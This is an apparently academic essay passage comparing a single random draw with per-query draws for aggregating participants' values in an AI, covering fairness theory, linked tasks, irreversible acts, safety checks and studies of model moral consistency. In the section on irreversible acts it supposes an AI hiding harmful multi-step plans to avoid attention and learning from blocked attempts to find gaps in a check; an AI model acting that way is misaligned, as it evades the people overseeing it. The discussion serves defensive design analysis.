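Criteria of social welfare can also be ex ante or ex post, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed which moral views are sensitive to the difference. He considered rules that choose from a set of possible divisions of utility and never pick one if another would be better for everyone. If such a rule gives people the same expected utilities whether it chooses before or after uncertainty is resolved, it must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Utilitarian and egalitarian rules are the only ones that meet a weaker condition, that choosing early never makes anyone worse off, and also give the same result when options that wouldn't have been chosen are removed.

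Suppose an AI serves two participants, and half its contested queries are about medicine and half about law. On a medical query, it can give the first participant up to 12 units or the second up to 4, and by mixing responses it can reach any point on the line between those outcomes. On a legal query, the maximums are reversed. An egalitarian designer who waits to see each query will equalise the participants every time, giving each 3 units. If she plans for both kinds of query together, she can let the first participant decide the medical queries and the second the legal ones, so that each expects 6 units per query. A utilitarian who weights the two equally chooses that arrangement whether she decides before or after seeing the query.

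For the 60, 30 and 10 camps, someone who judges the AI by its worst-off camp can reach different conclusions depending on whether she measures before or after the draw. Before the draw, the lowest expected share is 0.10 under both the single draw and the per-query draw. To measure after the draw, she takes the smallest share in each possible result and averages them. This expected lowest share is zero under the single draw, because two camps always get nothing. Under the per-query draw, it is about 0.096 over 20 queries and 0.100 over 10,000. It can never be higher than the lowest expected share.

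Barak and Talgam-Cohen study the same contrast with costs. In their model, people report their locations, a rule places a facility, and each person's cost is her distance from it. The location could also stand for a position in a political debate, or for how blunt an AI should be. If one person is at −1 and the other at 1, random dictatorship puts the facility at one of those two points. Each person's expected cost is 1, so the maximum expected cost is 1. But the person at the other point always has a cost of 2, so the expected maximum cost is 2.

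With any number of people on a line, one of their rules picks the leftmost report L or the rightmost report R, each with probability ½. Everybody has the same expected cost, since a person at x expects ½(x − L) + ½(R − x) = ½(R − L). No rule can make the largest expected cost smaller, because the costs of the people at the two ends always add up to at least R − L. The rule is also strategyproof. Nobody can pull either end closer to herself by lying, though a person at one end could push that end away from herself. For the expected maximum cost, the best guarantee any strategyproof rule on a line can give is 1.5 times the ideal.

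Repeating the draw for each query brings the two measures closer together if costs average out over queries. For the participants at −1 and 1, the larger of their two average costs over 100 independent draws is expected to be about 1.08, compared with 2 for a single draw. But random rules lose their advantage as the number of dimensions on which people differ grows. With many dimensions, no strategyproof rule can guarantee much less than twice the ideal cost by either measure, and a fixed dictator already guarantees at most twice. People's values for an AI plausibly have many dimensions, so the result on a line may be too optimistic.

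### Drawing again after losing

If a coin toss is fairer than giving the good to A, B might seem entitled to another toss after losing the first. The same argument would apply after every later toss, so nobody would ever get the good.

People do change their minds in this way. Suppose household A holds ten raffle tickets and you can assign ten more, all blue. Giving all ten to household B makes the chances equal. If people then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may reassign the blue tickets, most want to split them between A and B, although this undoes the equal chances they had just arranged. *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the ex ante fair option at the start and switch later to the ex post fair one.

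Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answered the general charge that anyone who violates the independence axiom will abandon her own plans. Those who make this charge assume that once a risk has passed, it has no bearing on what to do next. Machina replied that a person who has borne a risk has in a sense consumed it, and that this can still affect what she should choose. B had an even chance of winning the good, and that chance is part of how the government treated him.

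Epstein and Segal think this reply is even stronger for a society than for an individual, and they illustrate it with an example. Two people have a claim to two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 units of utility to either of them. Each would get 2 units of utility from one unit of money and 3 from both. Society maximises the product of their expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

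Suppose the first person wins. If society applies the same formula again to what is left, it will break its promise and give all the money to the loser, because 10 · 3 is more than 12 · 2. To keep to the plan, society has to update the formula to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which accounts for the chance each person had. The planned division then scores 172 and the alternative scores 156.

For the single draw, this means that the b and c camps can't demand a new draw merely because they lost. They may still object that the designer should have used a different procedure, but they could have raised that objection before the draw. Per-query randomization does draw again after every loss, but the designer announced this in advance and each result settles its own query, so drawing again is not inconsistent.

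Switching from one use to the other after seeing the result changes each camp's expected share. Suppose the designer announces a single draw, keeps the result if the a camp wins, and otherwise gives in to the disappointed majority and switches to a per-query draw. The a camp's expected share rises from 60 percent to 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.6, or 84 percent. The b camp's falls from 30 percent to 12, and the c camp's from 10 percent to 4.

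When new participants arrive after a draw, it is harder to say whether the earlier result should stand. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case by the philosopher Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall into the sea, and the captain has only one buoy. B wins a lottery for it, but C and D fall in before the captain throws it. If the captain holds a new lottery among B, C and D with equal chances, A and B each had an overall chance of 1/6, while C and D each had 1/3. Vong would ignore the first result and give all four sailors a chance of 1/4. Broome objected that this treats B's victory as worthless. He suggested a second lottery in which B has a chance of 1/2 and C and D have 1/4 each, so that everybody has 1/4 overall and the first draw still counts. Le Blevennec defends Broome's proposal.

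The same method would work for an AI. If 100 newcomers joined after a single draw among 100 participants, the designer could keep the first winner with probability ½ and otherwise pick a newcomer at random. Each of the 200 people would then have had a 1/200 chance. But this reopens a result that was supposed to be final. If the designer refuses to reopen it, everyone who arrives later has no chance. Under the per-query draw, the designer only has to add the newcomers to the list for future queries.

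### How much each extra response is worth

A participant whose welfare is not linear in her camp's share of responses has a reason unrelated to fairness to prefer either the single draw or per-query randomization. Suppose a member of the c camp values a share s at √s. The single draw gives her all the responses with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9, so its expected value is 0.10. Per-query randomization gives her a steady 10 percent share, which is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. If she instead values a share at s², the single draw is still worth 0.10, but the steady share is worth 0.01.

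| Value of share s to a c camp member | Single draw | Per-query draw, 20 queries | Per-query draw, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s² | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.01 |

Whether a member prefers the mixture or the single draw depends on the shape of her curve, not the size of her camp. With the square-root curve, a member of camp a also prefers the mixture, by 0.77 to 0.60. With the squared curve, she prefers the single draw, by 0.60 to 0.36.

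The square-root curve fits people who mainly want their view to appear among the AI's responses. A religious minority may want an AI that sometimes explains a moral question in the minority's own terms, so that users know the view exists. Even a small share of responses achieves much of that. Someone who values open debate may have the same curve for every camp's view, including the ones she rejects.

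The squared curve fits people who want the AI to follow a standard that works only if the AI almost always follows it. For example, someone may think the AI should never reveal personal information about private individuals. If it refuses one request in ten, people who want the information can ask again, so the refusals protect almost nobody. Most of the benefit comes from refusing the last few percent of requests. But a strict moral view isn't enough to produce this curve. Someone who considers each disclosure a separate and equally bad wrong has a straight line and should be indifferent between the two uses.

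Harsanyi's view gives no weight to equal chances, but it can still favor either the single draw or the long-run mixture. If all 100 participants have the square-root curve, the single draw gives them a total of 46 units of expected utility and the mixture about 66. If they all have the squared curve, the totals are 46 and about 24. A utilitarian designer should therefore find out how people value shares before choosing between the two. The curves may differ between participants and topics, and people who know how the designer will use their answers have a reason to distort them.

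### When one query decides everything

The per-query draw has a small standard deviation only when a participant has many queries of similar importance. If the weights of her queries add up to 1, the standard deviation of her weighted share is 0.30 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 20 equally weighted queries, this is 0.067. If one of the 20 carries nine tenths of the weight, it is 0.27, almost as high as under the single draw.

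Suppose a member of the c camp asks the AI many things over the years, and once asks whether to agree to stop her father's life support. The per-query draw gives her the response her values call for with probability 0.1, as the single draw would have. If the draw goes against her, she may act on the response, and getting her way on later questions about recipes or manners won't make up for that. She also won't benefit from other members of her camp getting the response they wanted, unless she cares about the camp as well as her own case. Under either method, her only protection on that query is her ex ante chance.

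Reserving important queries for particular camps doesn't reliably solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance which queries will matter. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) give an example with two fishers, Tina and Sam, who each want a different species. Two fishing grounds yield 5 tons of each species, and a third yields 1,000 tons of a given species with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. If Tina takes the two reliable grounds and Sam takes the third, each expects 10 tons of the species they want. But the chance that neither envies the other once they know the catch is only 0.0099. Similarly, a camp that accepted control over one rare topic as its fair share of expected importance could be as disappointed as Sam if that topic turned out not to matter.

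### Guarantees that hold before and after

Some procedures give people exactly fair chances and also limit how unequal the results can be. Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, begins with two people who both rank three items a, b, c. If a coin toss decides who gets all three items, each person has a 50% chance of getting each item. The chances are the same if the toss decides who gets a and who gets both b and c, but only this second lottery guarantees that each person gets something.

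The usual ex ante standard in this field is envy-freeness, which means that nobody would prefer another person's prospects to her own. Picking one person at random to receive everything satisfies it trivially. After the draw, envy-freeness is often impossible, so researchers use a weaker standard called EF1, which allows envy only if removing one item from the envied person's bundle would end it. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) proved that there is always a lottery that is exactly envy-free ex ante and satisfies EF1 in every possible result, provided that people value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. They also proved that these two properties cannot always be combined with ex ante efficiency.

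Aziz gives a simpler construction. People "eat" the items at equal speed, each starting with her favourite and moving on to the next when it runs out. The fraction of an item that someone eats becomes her probability of getting it. The procedure then divides the eating into rounds in which each person eats one item's worth, and converts the result into a lottery that gives each person one whole item per round, adding dummy items if there aren't enough.

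Suppose two participants disagree on four queries, and each values deciding them at 8, 4, 2 and 1 units. In the first round, they each eat half of the 8-unit query and then half of the 4-unit query. In the second, they do the same with the other two. The lottery then lets one person decide the 8-unit query and the other the 4-unit query, and gives each of them one of the remaining two. Each person has a ½ chance of deciding any given query, as under random dictatorship, but is guaranteed at least 5 of the 15 units.

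Under the single draw, the loser always gets 0. With an independent draw for each query, someone gets 0 with probability 1/8. Half the time, the same person wins both of the most valuable queries, and the other person still envies the winner whichever one query is removed. Independent draws therefore fail EF1 half the time here, even though both people have equal chances.

The comparison with an AI is imperfect. In the models, each item belongs to one person, whereas everyone in a camp benefits when any member's values decide a query. Participants might also gain by lying about their preferences. Aziz proves that groups can't do so when each person either wants an item or doesn't, but his guarantee doesn't extend to people with finer preferences, such as the two participants above. The construction also needs all the queries in advance, which a working AI doesn't have.

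Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, study items that arrive one at a time and must be assigned immediately, before later ones are known. No procedure in this setting can guarantee any positive fraction of the usual fairness standards in every possible result, so they study what people get on average or with high probability. Each person's score is the value of what she received plus the value of the best item she missed, divided by the value of an equal share of the total, with a maximum of 1. All values are by her own valuation. A result's score is the lowest score any person gets, and they call the average of this score over the random results expected realized fairness.

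With two participants who disagree on 100 equally important queries, the single draw always scores 0.02, because the loser gets nothing and is credited with one missed query against a fair share of 50. Independent draws score about 0.94 on average, but they do much worse when many people compete for a few valuable items. Chen and Long prove that the guaranteed average score of independent draws falls towards zero at a rate of 1/log n as the number of people, n, grows. A procedure that coordinates the draws keeps this guaranteed score at about 0.38 or more for large n. It offers each item to people in a fixed order, and each person accepts exactly one item from each fixed-size group of similarly valued items that reach her. People still have exactly equal chances, but a long run of bad luck becomes much less likely.

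Coordination doesn't help as much with envy. Any online procedure, coordinated or not, has some sequences of items on which it can't guarantee even a small fraction of EF1 with confidence above (n + 1)/(2n), where n is the number of people. This limit is 75 percent for two people and falls towards 50 percent as more people join.

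## Linked queries, long tasks and irreversible actions

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the single draw and the per-query draw are equivalent, but the equivalence requires welfare to add up across queries. Welfare doesn't add up this way when an AI makes several choices that have to fit together.

### Choices that have to fit together

Suppose Maya and Leo share an AI that books their trip together, and each has a weight of ½. Maya's values call for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there, while Leo's call for the same in Oslo. If one person's values decide both bookings, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If each person's values decide one booking, they have a flight to one city and a hotel in the other, and both get −1.

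Under a single draw, each person gets 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so each expects 0.5. With independent draws, the same person's values decide both bookings only half the time, and otherwise each person gets −1. Each therefore expects ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (−1) = −0.25.

Both methods book a Lisbon flight half the time and a Lisbon hotel half the time, so a model that scores each booking separately gives them the same expected score, whatever scores it uses. Maya's welfare can't be written as a flight score plus a hotel score. If it could, the two matching trips would be worth as much to her in total as the two mismatched trips, since each pair contains one flight to each city and one hotel in each city. In fact the matching trips are worth 1 in total and the mismatched trips −2.

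Linked queries also give people a reason to lie under the per-query draw. If Maya pretends to want Oslo and Leo is honest, the AI always books Oslo, and she gets 0 instead of −0.25. Leo could also gain by pretending to want Lisbon, but if both pretend, each gets −0.25 again. Under the single draw, honesty remains Maya's best strategy, because pretending would lower her expected welfare from 0.5 to 0.

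The AI could avoid the mismatch by considering what it has already done. Suppose it has booked a flight to Lisbon and then draws Leo for the hotel. Given that flight, Leo's values favour a hotel in Lisbon, because a trip he likes less is still better than a useless one. If the AI always takes the earlier booking into account, every trip matches and each person again expects 0.5. This only works if the AI knows about the flight when it books the hotel, which it may not if the two requests come in separate conversations.

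Even an AI that sees everything it has done can waste effort by changing direction. Suppose a hospital has 20 consent forms. Ten let it share a patient's data unless the patient objects, and ten require the patient's permission first. Two equally weighted participants disagree about which version is right. The AI rewrites one form at a time and finishes when all 20 match. With a single draw at the start, it finishes in ten steps. With a new draw before each rewrite, the number of forms of each kind rises and falls at random, and the AI needs 100 steps on average. With 40 forms, the figures are 20 steps and 400. Each participant still has an even chance of getting her version, but whenever she is drawn, the AI follows her values as if she would also decide every later step, so she has no reason to give way when the other version is nearly complete.

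### How many choices an agent makes in one task

In the example with camps of 60, 30 and 10 participants, the chance that the same camp's values decide both steps of a two-step task is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The chance that one camp decides every step falls to about 8 percent for five steps and 0.6 percent for ten. If members of the same camp would carry out the task in different ways, the lottery has to pick the same person each time for the steps to follow one approach, and the chance of that for two steps is 1 in 100.

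How much this matters depends on how long a task an AI can complete without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, which may differ greatly from how long it takes the AI. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Suppose a 12-hour task includes one contested choice for each hour of human work. With a new draw for each choice, the chance that one camp's values decide all 12 is 0.2 percent.

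The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR has few tasks that long. The model is also less reliable on longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts its horizon at about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

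Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than METR's tests and that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in practice. He relies partly on internal data from OpenAI. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even a three-hour task with one contested choice an hour has only a 24 percent chance of following the same camp's values throughout.

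In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models' weak judgment may keep people from giving them tasks that are mainly about contested values, but contested choices will still come up during long coding or office tasks.

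### Reproducing a single draw step by step

A designer might want the coherence of a single draw without storing whose values the lottery picked. Game theory shows when this is possible. A mixed strategy is a lottery over complete plans, drawn before the first move, so it corresponds to the single draw. A behaviour strategy specifies separate probabilities for the actions at each decision point. In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved that in any finite game, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy, or the reverse, without changing the probability of any outcome. Perfect recall means that she remembers all her past moves and everything she knew when she made them.

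Under the matching behaviour strategy, the AI gives weight at each step only to participants whose plans fit everything it has done so far, so the steps aren't independent draws. Suppose that on a task's first step, the a and b camps want the same action and the c camp wants a different one. The AI takes the shared action with probability 0.9. If it does, it drops the c camp and rescales the remaining weights from 0.6 and 0.3 to ⅔ and ⅓. When the a and b camps later disagree, it follows the a camp with probability ⅔. Its overall chance of following the a camp's plan is 0.9 · ⅔ = 0.6, the same as under a single draw.

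This method fails without memory. If the AI books Maya and Leo's flight and hotel in separate conversations and chooses the city independently each time, no probabilities give both of them an expected welfare of 0.5. Their expected welfare can add up to 1 only if the bookings always match, and independent choices always match only if the AI always books the same city. The designer can still give each of them 0.5 by storing one random number that both conversations use, but this amounts to storing the result of the draw.

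Some AI systems act only on their current situation, which researchers call the state. A stationary policy is a rule that gives the same probabilities of actions whenever the AI is in the same state, whatever happened earlier. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study how to combine people's preferred policies into one. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action a in each state s:

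d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the AI is in state s and takes action a at time t), summed over all times t.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later times count for less. If a participant gets a fixed reward each time the AI takes a particular action in a particular state, her expected discounted welfare is found by multiplying each reward by the occupancy of its state-action pair and adding up the results. Two policies with the same occupancy measure are therefore equally good for her.

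Drawing participant i with probability λᵢ and following her policy permanently gives an expected occupancy measure that is the weighted average of the participants' own. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the occupancy measures of all policies form the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies, so any weighted average of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Alamdari and colleagues give the formula for recovering a policy from its occupancy measure, which is to divide d(s, a) by the total for state s. Applied to the average, it gives

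π(a | s) = Σ λᵢ · dᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a | s) / Σ λᵢ · dᵢ(s),

where dᵢ(s) is how often participant i's policy would be in state s. The new policy weights each participant by how often her own policy would have brought the AI to that state. Redrawing at every step leaves these frequencies out:

π(a | s) = Σ λᵢ · πᵢ(a | s).

The two formulas agree if all participants' policies visit any given state equally often. Ordinary chatbot queries meet this condition if users send the same queries whatever the AI replies, which is why Wojtowicz and colleagues found no difference between the two uses.

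An AI's actions can change its later situation, as in this example of an online forum. Each morning, the AI can switch the forum between showing posts immediately and holding them for a moderator's approval. On the first morning, posts appear immediately. Rosa wants to keep it that way, Tom wants posts held for approval, and each has a weight of ½. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each morning counts 1 percent less than the one before.

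Rosa's policy always lets posts appear at once, so it spends all its time in that state, for a total weight of 1. Tom's policy is in that state only on the first morning, which has a weight of 0.01. The stationary policy that reproduces a single draw therefore gives Tom a weight of 0.01/1.01, or about 1 percent, while posts appear at once. Only Tom's policy leads to the forum requiring approval, so once it does, he gets all the weight and the AI never switches back.

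| Method | Discounted share of mornings when posts appear at once | Discounted share of mornings with a switch | Chance that posts appear at once after 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 50.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Stationary policy that reproduces it | 50.5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| New draw every morning | 50.5% | 50% | 50% |

All three methods divide the time between Rosa and Tom in the same way. But drawing again every morning changes the rules every other day on average, which matters if users need to know how the forum works.

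The stationary policy matches the single draw's discounted totals but not its possible histories. It always ends up requiring approval, after about 100 mornings on average. Rosa shouldn't mind if she discounts the future at 1 percent a day, since everything after the thousandth morning then counts for less than 0.01 percent of the total. If she cares as much about the tenth year as the first, she is much worse off than under the single draw. The stationary policy is also harder to implement than storing the result of a draw, because the designer has to work out how often each participant's policy would visit each state, which is impractical for an agent that writes software or browses the internet.

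### Acts that nobody can undo

Repeated draws are most dangerous when a single response can cause permanent harm. Suppose an AI with 1,000 participants has access to a hospital's patient records and could publish them. One participant, whose weight is 0.001, has values that call for publishing them at every opportunity. She may believe that all medical data should be public, or she may have filled in the designer's questionnaire carelessly.

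Under a single draw, the chance that the AI publishes the records is 0.001. With 10,000 independent draws, the chance that it publishes them at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. That chance passes 50 percent after 693 draws.

This is consistent with the two methods being equivalent in expectation. Under either one, the AI is expected to follow this participant's values on ten queries. If each of those queries did the same amount of separate harm, the expected harm would also be the same. But the first publication does nearly all the damage, so the harm depends mainly on whether publication happens at least once. With a single draw, the ten expected queries all come from one unlikely result, while drawing for each query spreads them over nearly every possible run.

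The calculation assumes that every query gives the AI an opportunity to publish the records. If only one query in 100 does, 10,000 queries provide 100 opportunities, and the chance falls to 9.5 percent. A widely used AI would still reach 10,000 opportunities eventually.

If the single draw picks this participant, her values permanently control everything the AI does. The AI could then pursue harmful plans with many steps and choose its other responses to avoid attracting attention. Repeated draws make such plans harder to complete. If a harmful act requires two consecutive steps under her values, the chance that it happens within 10,000 per-query draws is about 1 percent, still ten times the risk under the single draw. If it requires three, the chance is about 0.001 percent, a hundredth of the risk under the single draw. This protection depends on other participants' values interrupting the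 plan. If each step has a lasting effect that nobody reverses, the steps don't have to be consecutive. The three-step act then needs only three draws of her values in total, and the chance of at least that many is 99.7 percent.

For an act that takes only one response, the choice between a single draw and per-query draws depends on how bad the act is compared with permanent control. Let R be the harm from the act and C the total harm from permanent control by those values, including the act. The expected harm is 0.001 · C under the single draw and almost exactly R under 10,000 per-query draws. Per-query draws are worse unless permanent control is at least about 1,000 times as bad as the act. A ratio that large is plausible if the act is publishing one hospital's records and the AI runs much of a country's administration, but hard to believe if the act is itself a catastrophe.

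### Limits that apply whoever is drawn

The designer can reduce both dangers by forbidding certain acts regardless of which values the lottery picks. Before the AI carries out a response, a separate check compares the response with a list of forbidden acts and blocks it if it matches. The next table gives the chance that the AI publishes the records at least once in 10,000 queries, assuming that each query offers an opportunity and that the check misses attempts independently.

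| Attempts the check misses | Single draw | Per-query draw |
|---|---|---|
| All (no limit) | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.063% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

A check that misses one attempt in 100 barely reduces the risk of the single draw, because an AI permanently controlled by these values will try 10,000 times. It reduces the risk of the per-query draw much more, but that risk remains high. With a very reliable check, the two methods become almost equally safe. Both have the same expected number of successful attempts, and when that number is far below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one success. However, the table may understate the risk of the single draw, because an AI that permanently pursues a forbidden act could learn from its blocked attempts and search for a gap in the list.

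If the designer fixes the list before collecting reports, random dictatorship stays strategyproof, because whoever the lottery picks still gets her favourite permitted response. But the rule is no longer unanimous, because the AI will refuse a forbidden act even if every participant wants it.

Limits also make the AI less neutral between participants. A rule against irreversible acts, for example, usually favours people who want the AI to do nothing. Suppose the c camp thinks an AI should alert the police whenever a user describes a serious crime, while the other camps think it should keep the conversation private. Nobody can take back a report to the police, so a cautious designer might forbid the AI to contact anyone without the user's permission. The c camp's chance of getting its way on these queries then falls from 10 percent to zero. If these queries make up one in 200 contested queries,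 the camp's overall share falls only to 9.95 percent, but they may be the ones its members care about most. The c camp could also argue that keeping quiet is sometimes irreversible too, for instance when the user's victim is still in danger.

The c camp loses less if a person must approve the act first than if the act is banned, because the AI would still recommend a report in 10 percent of cases. But that person then decides whether to follow the recommendation, and her values were not part of the lottery.

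Wojtowicz and colleagues set a different kind of limit in some of their AIs by guaranteeing each participant a minimum level of welfare, such as the level that coin tosses would give her. They prove that imposing this floor has the same result as giving extra weight to participants who would otherwise fall below it. In the Community Alignment data, the floors removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

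Such a floor doesn't rule out an irreversible act. It applies to a participant's average over all queries, so it can hold even when one response ruins her, if the model counts that response as one bad result among many good ones. The floor also depends on people's reported preferences, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how badly the AI would treat them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights and floors concentrates power in whoever does it, though they point out that ordinary RLHF already involves similar choices. Choosing a list of forbidden acts also concentrates power in whoever writes it.

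Participants could set the limits themselves. Alamdari and colleagues adapt the proportional veto core, which lets any x percent of the participants rule out x percent of the alternatives. Here the alternatives are policies, and the procedure measures a set of policies by its volume in the space of occupancy measures. Each participant in turn removes roughly an equal volume of the policies she likes least, and some policies always remain. The procedure treats the participant who wants to publish the records like everyone else. But a policy that publishes them once in a million queries is very close to one that never does, so vetoing by volume may leave a small risk of publication. Participants who expect others to veto the worst policies can also save their own vetoes for other policies. A designer who wants an act's probability as close to zero as possible still has to forbid the act outright.

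### How consistent models' moral answers already are

A single draw makes the AI's behaviour coherent only if the AI applies the chosen values consistently. Recent experiments suggest that language models are not fully consistent, and that small changes in how people present a question can affect their answers more than chance does.

The largest of these experiments is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, chose among five verdicts about who was to blame. When the researchers asked the same question three times, the verdicts differed in 4 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model.

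They then changed the wording while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same query would. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, altered 22 to 28 percent. Four models built to reason at length before answering changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

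These models are now old. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and its yes-or-no verdict varied on at most seven of the 100. When Madur reworded ten of the scenarios, each model gave the same verdict to both versions in nine or ten cases. The test was small, and Madur wrote the scenarios himself, with no independent ethicists checking them.

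Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. They asked three small models (7 to 20 billion parameters) three related questions about each scenario from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers compared them in pairs. The models hardly ever contradicted themselves for some combinations of scenario and theory, but in the worst case 78 percent of the pairs conflicted. Some of the conflicts may reflect differences between the three questions, which emphasised slightly different moral tensions.

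Training can make a model more consistent in one respect without making it consistent in others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3 percent of highly ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 percent after. But when the researchers described a conflict from each side in turn, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 percent of cases before training and 44.0 percent after. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples lowered both figures further, to 2.1 and 26.8 percent.

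Long tasks add another difficulty because an AI could begin with one participant's values and gradually drift away from them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examined how models' beliefs change over extended interactions, including conversations in which someone tries to argue them out of a position on a moral dilemma. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) provides a way to test for this drift, using dilemmas that introduce new conflicts of values as they escalate over five steps.

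The per-query draw adds much more inconsistency than the models tested by van Nuenen and Sachdeva show when asked the same question again. Those models gave three identical verdicts in 87 to 96 percent of cases, although many of the cases were not close calls. If the AI with three camps faces the same contested query three times, all three responses will follow the same camp only 24 percent of the time. On long tasks, a single draw would keep most of its advantage even if the model followed the chosen values imperfectly. A model that departs from them on 5 percent of contested choices would still follow them on all 12 choices of a task 54 percent of the time. With independent draws, the chance that all 12 choices follow the same camp is 0.2 percent.

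### The comparison with courts and agencies

A defender of the per-query draw can reply that people already live with institutions that are inconsistent across cases. Many courts assign cases at random to judges who differ in how they rule. Two officials in the same agency may reach different decisions on similar applications. Few people conclude from this that one judge should be chosen by lot to decide all future cases.

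Majority voting doesn't guarantee coherence either, as legal theorists have long known. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she has to pay. She has to pay if the first two answers are yes, and not otherwise. One judge answers yes to all three questions, one thinks the contract was valid but not broken, and one thinks it was broken but not valid. Majorities find that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but a majority also finds that she doesn't have to pay. Drawing a judge separately for each question gives incoherent answers 48 percent of the time, while drawing one judge for all three never does. A designer who replaces the per-query draw with a vote on each query may still get an incoherent AI.

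The comparison with courts is weaker as a defence of drawing again within a task. A court normally keeps the same judge or panel for all the linked questions in a case, so its inconsistencies are mostly between cases that don't depend on one another. That is more like an AI that keeps one draw for a whole task than one that draws at every step. For unrelated queries, the comparison does answer the objection about coherence, because one person's flight booking doesn't depend on a stranger's hotel booking, but it leaves open whether treating similar people differently is fair.

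Courts also have ways to limit the effects of their disagreements. Higher courts overrule outlying decisions and set precedents that bring later ones closer together. Under the per-query draw, two responses to the same contested query will follow different camps 54 percent of the time, however long the AI runs. A losing party usually can't refile the same case in the hope of a friendlier judge, but a chatbot user can repeat her question, and after 22 tries she has a 90 percent chance of having received the response that only the c camp wants. Courts can often suspend an order that would cause irreparable harm until a higher court has reviewed it, while an AI that acts immediately on each draw leaves no time for anyone to object.

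## Whether those who lose the draw can accept the result

Whichever use the designer chooses, some participants will have to live with responses they think are wrong. Whether they can accept this involves three questions: whether the procedure treats people as equals, whether anyone can justify the result to those it binds, and whether people actually put up with it. The answers can differ. A lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, caused a public outcry, yet Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries*, much as Broome does, that lotteries are fair when people have equal claims. Conversely, people may accept a draw that somebody has secretly rigged.

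### Equal chances without majority rule

The case for the single draw rests mainly on equality. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed, as a thought experiment, that each electoral district draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate named on it, which amounts to random dictatorship. Every voter in a district would have the same chance of deciding the result, however the others voted. Amar points out that under majority rule a 10 percent minority may lose every election.

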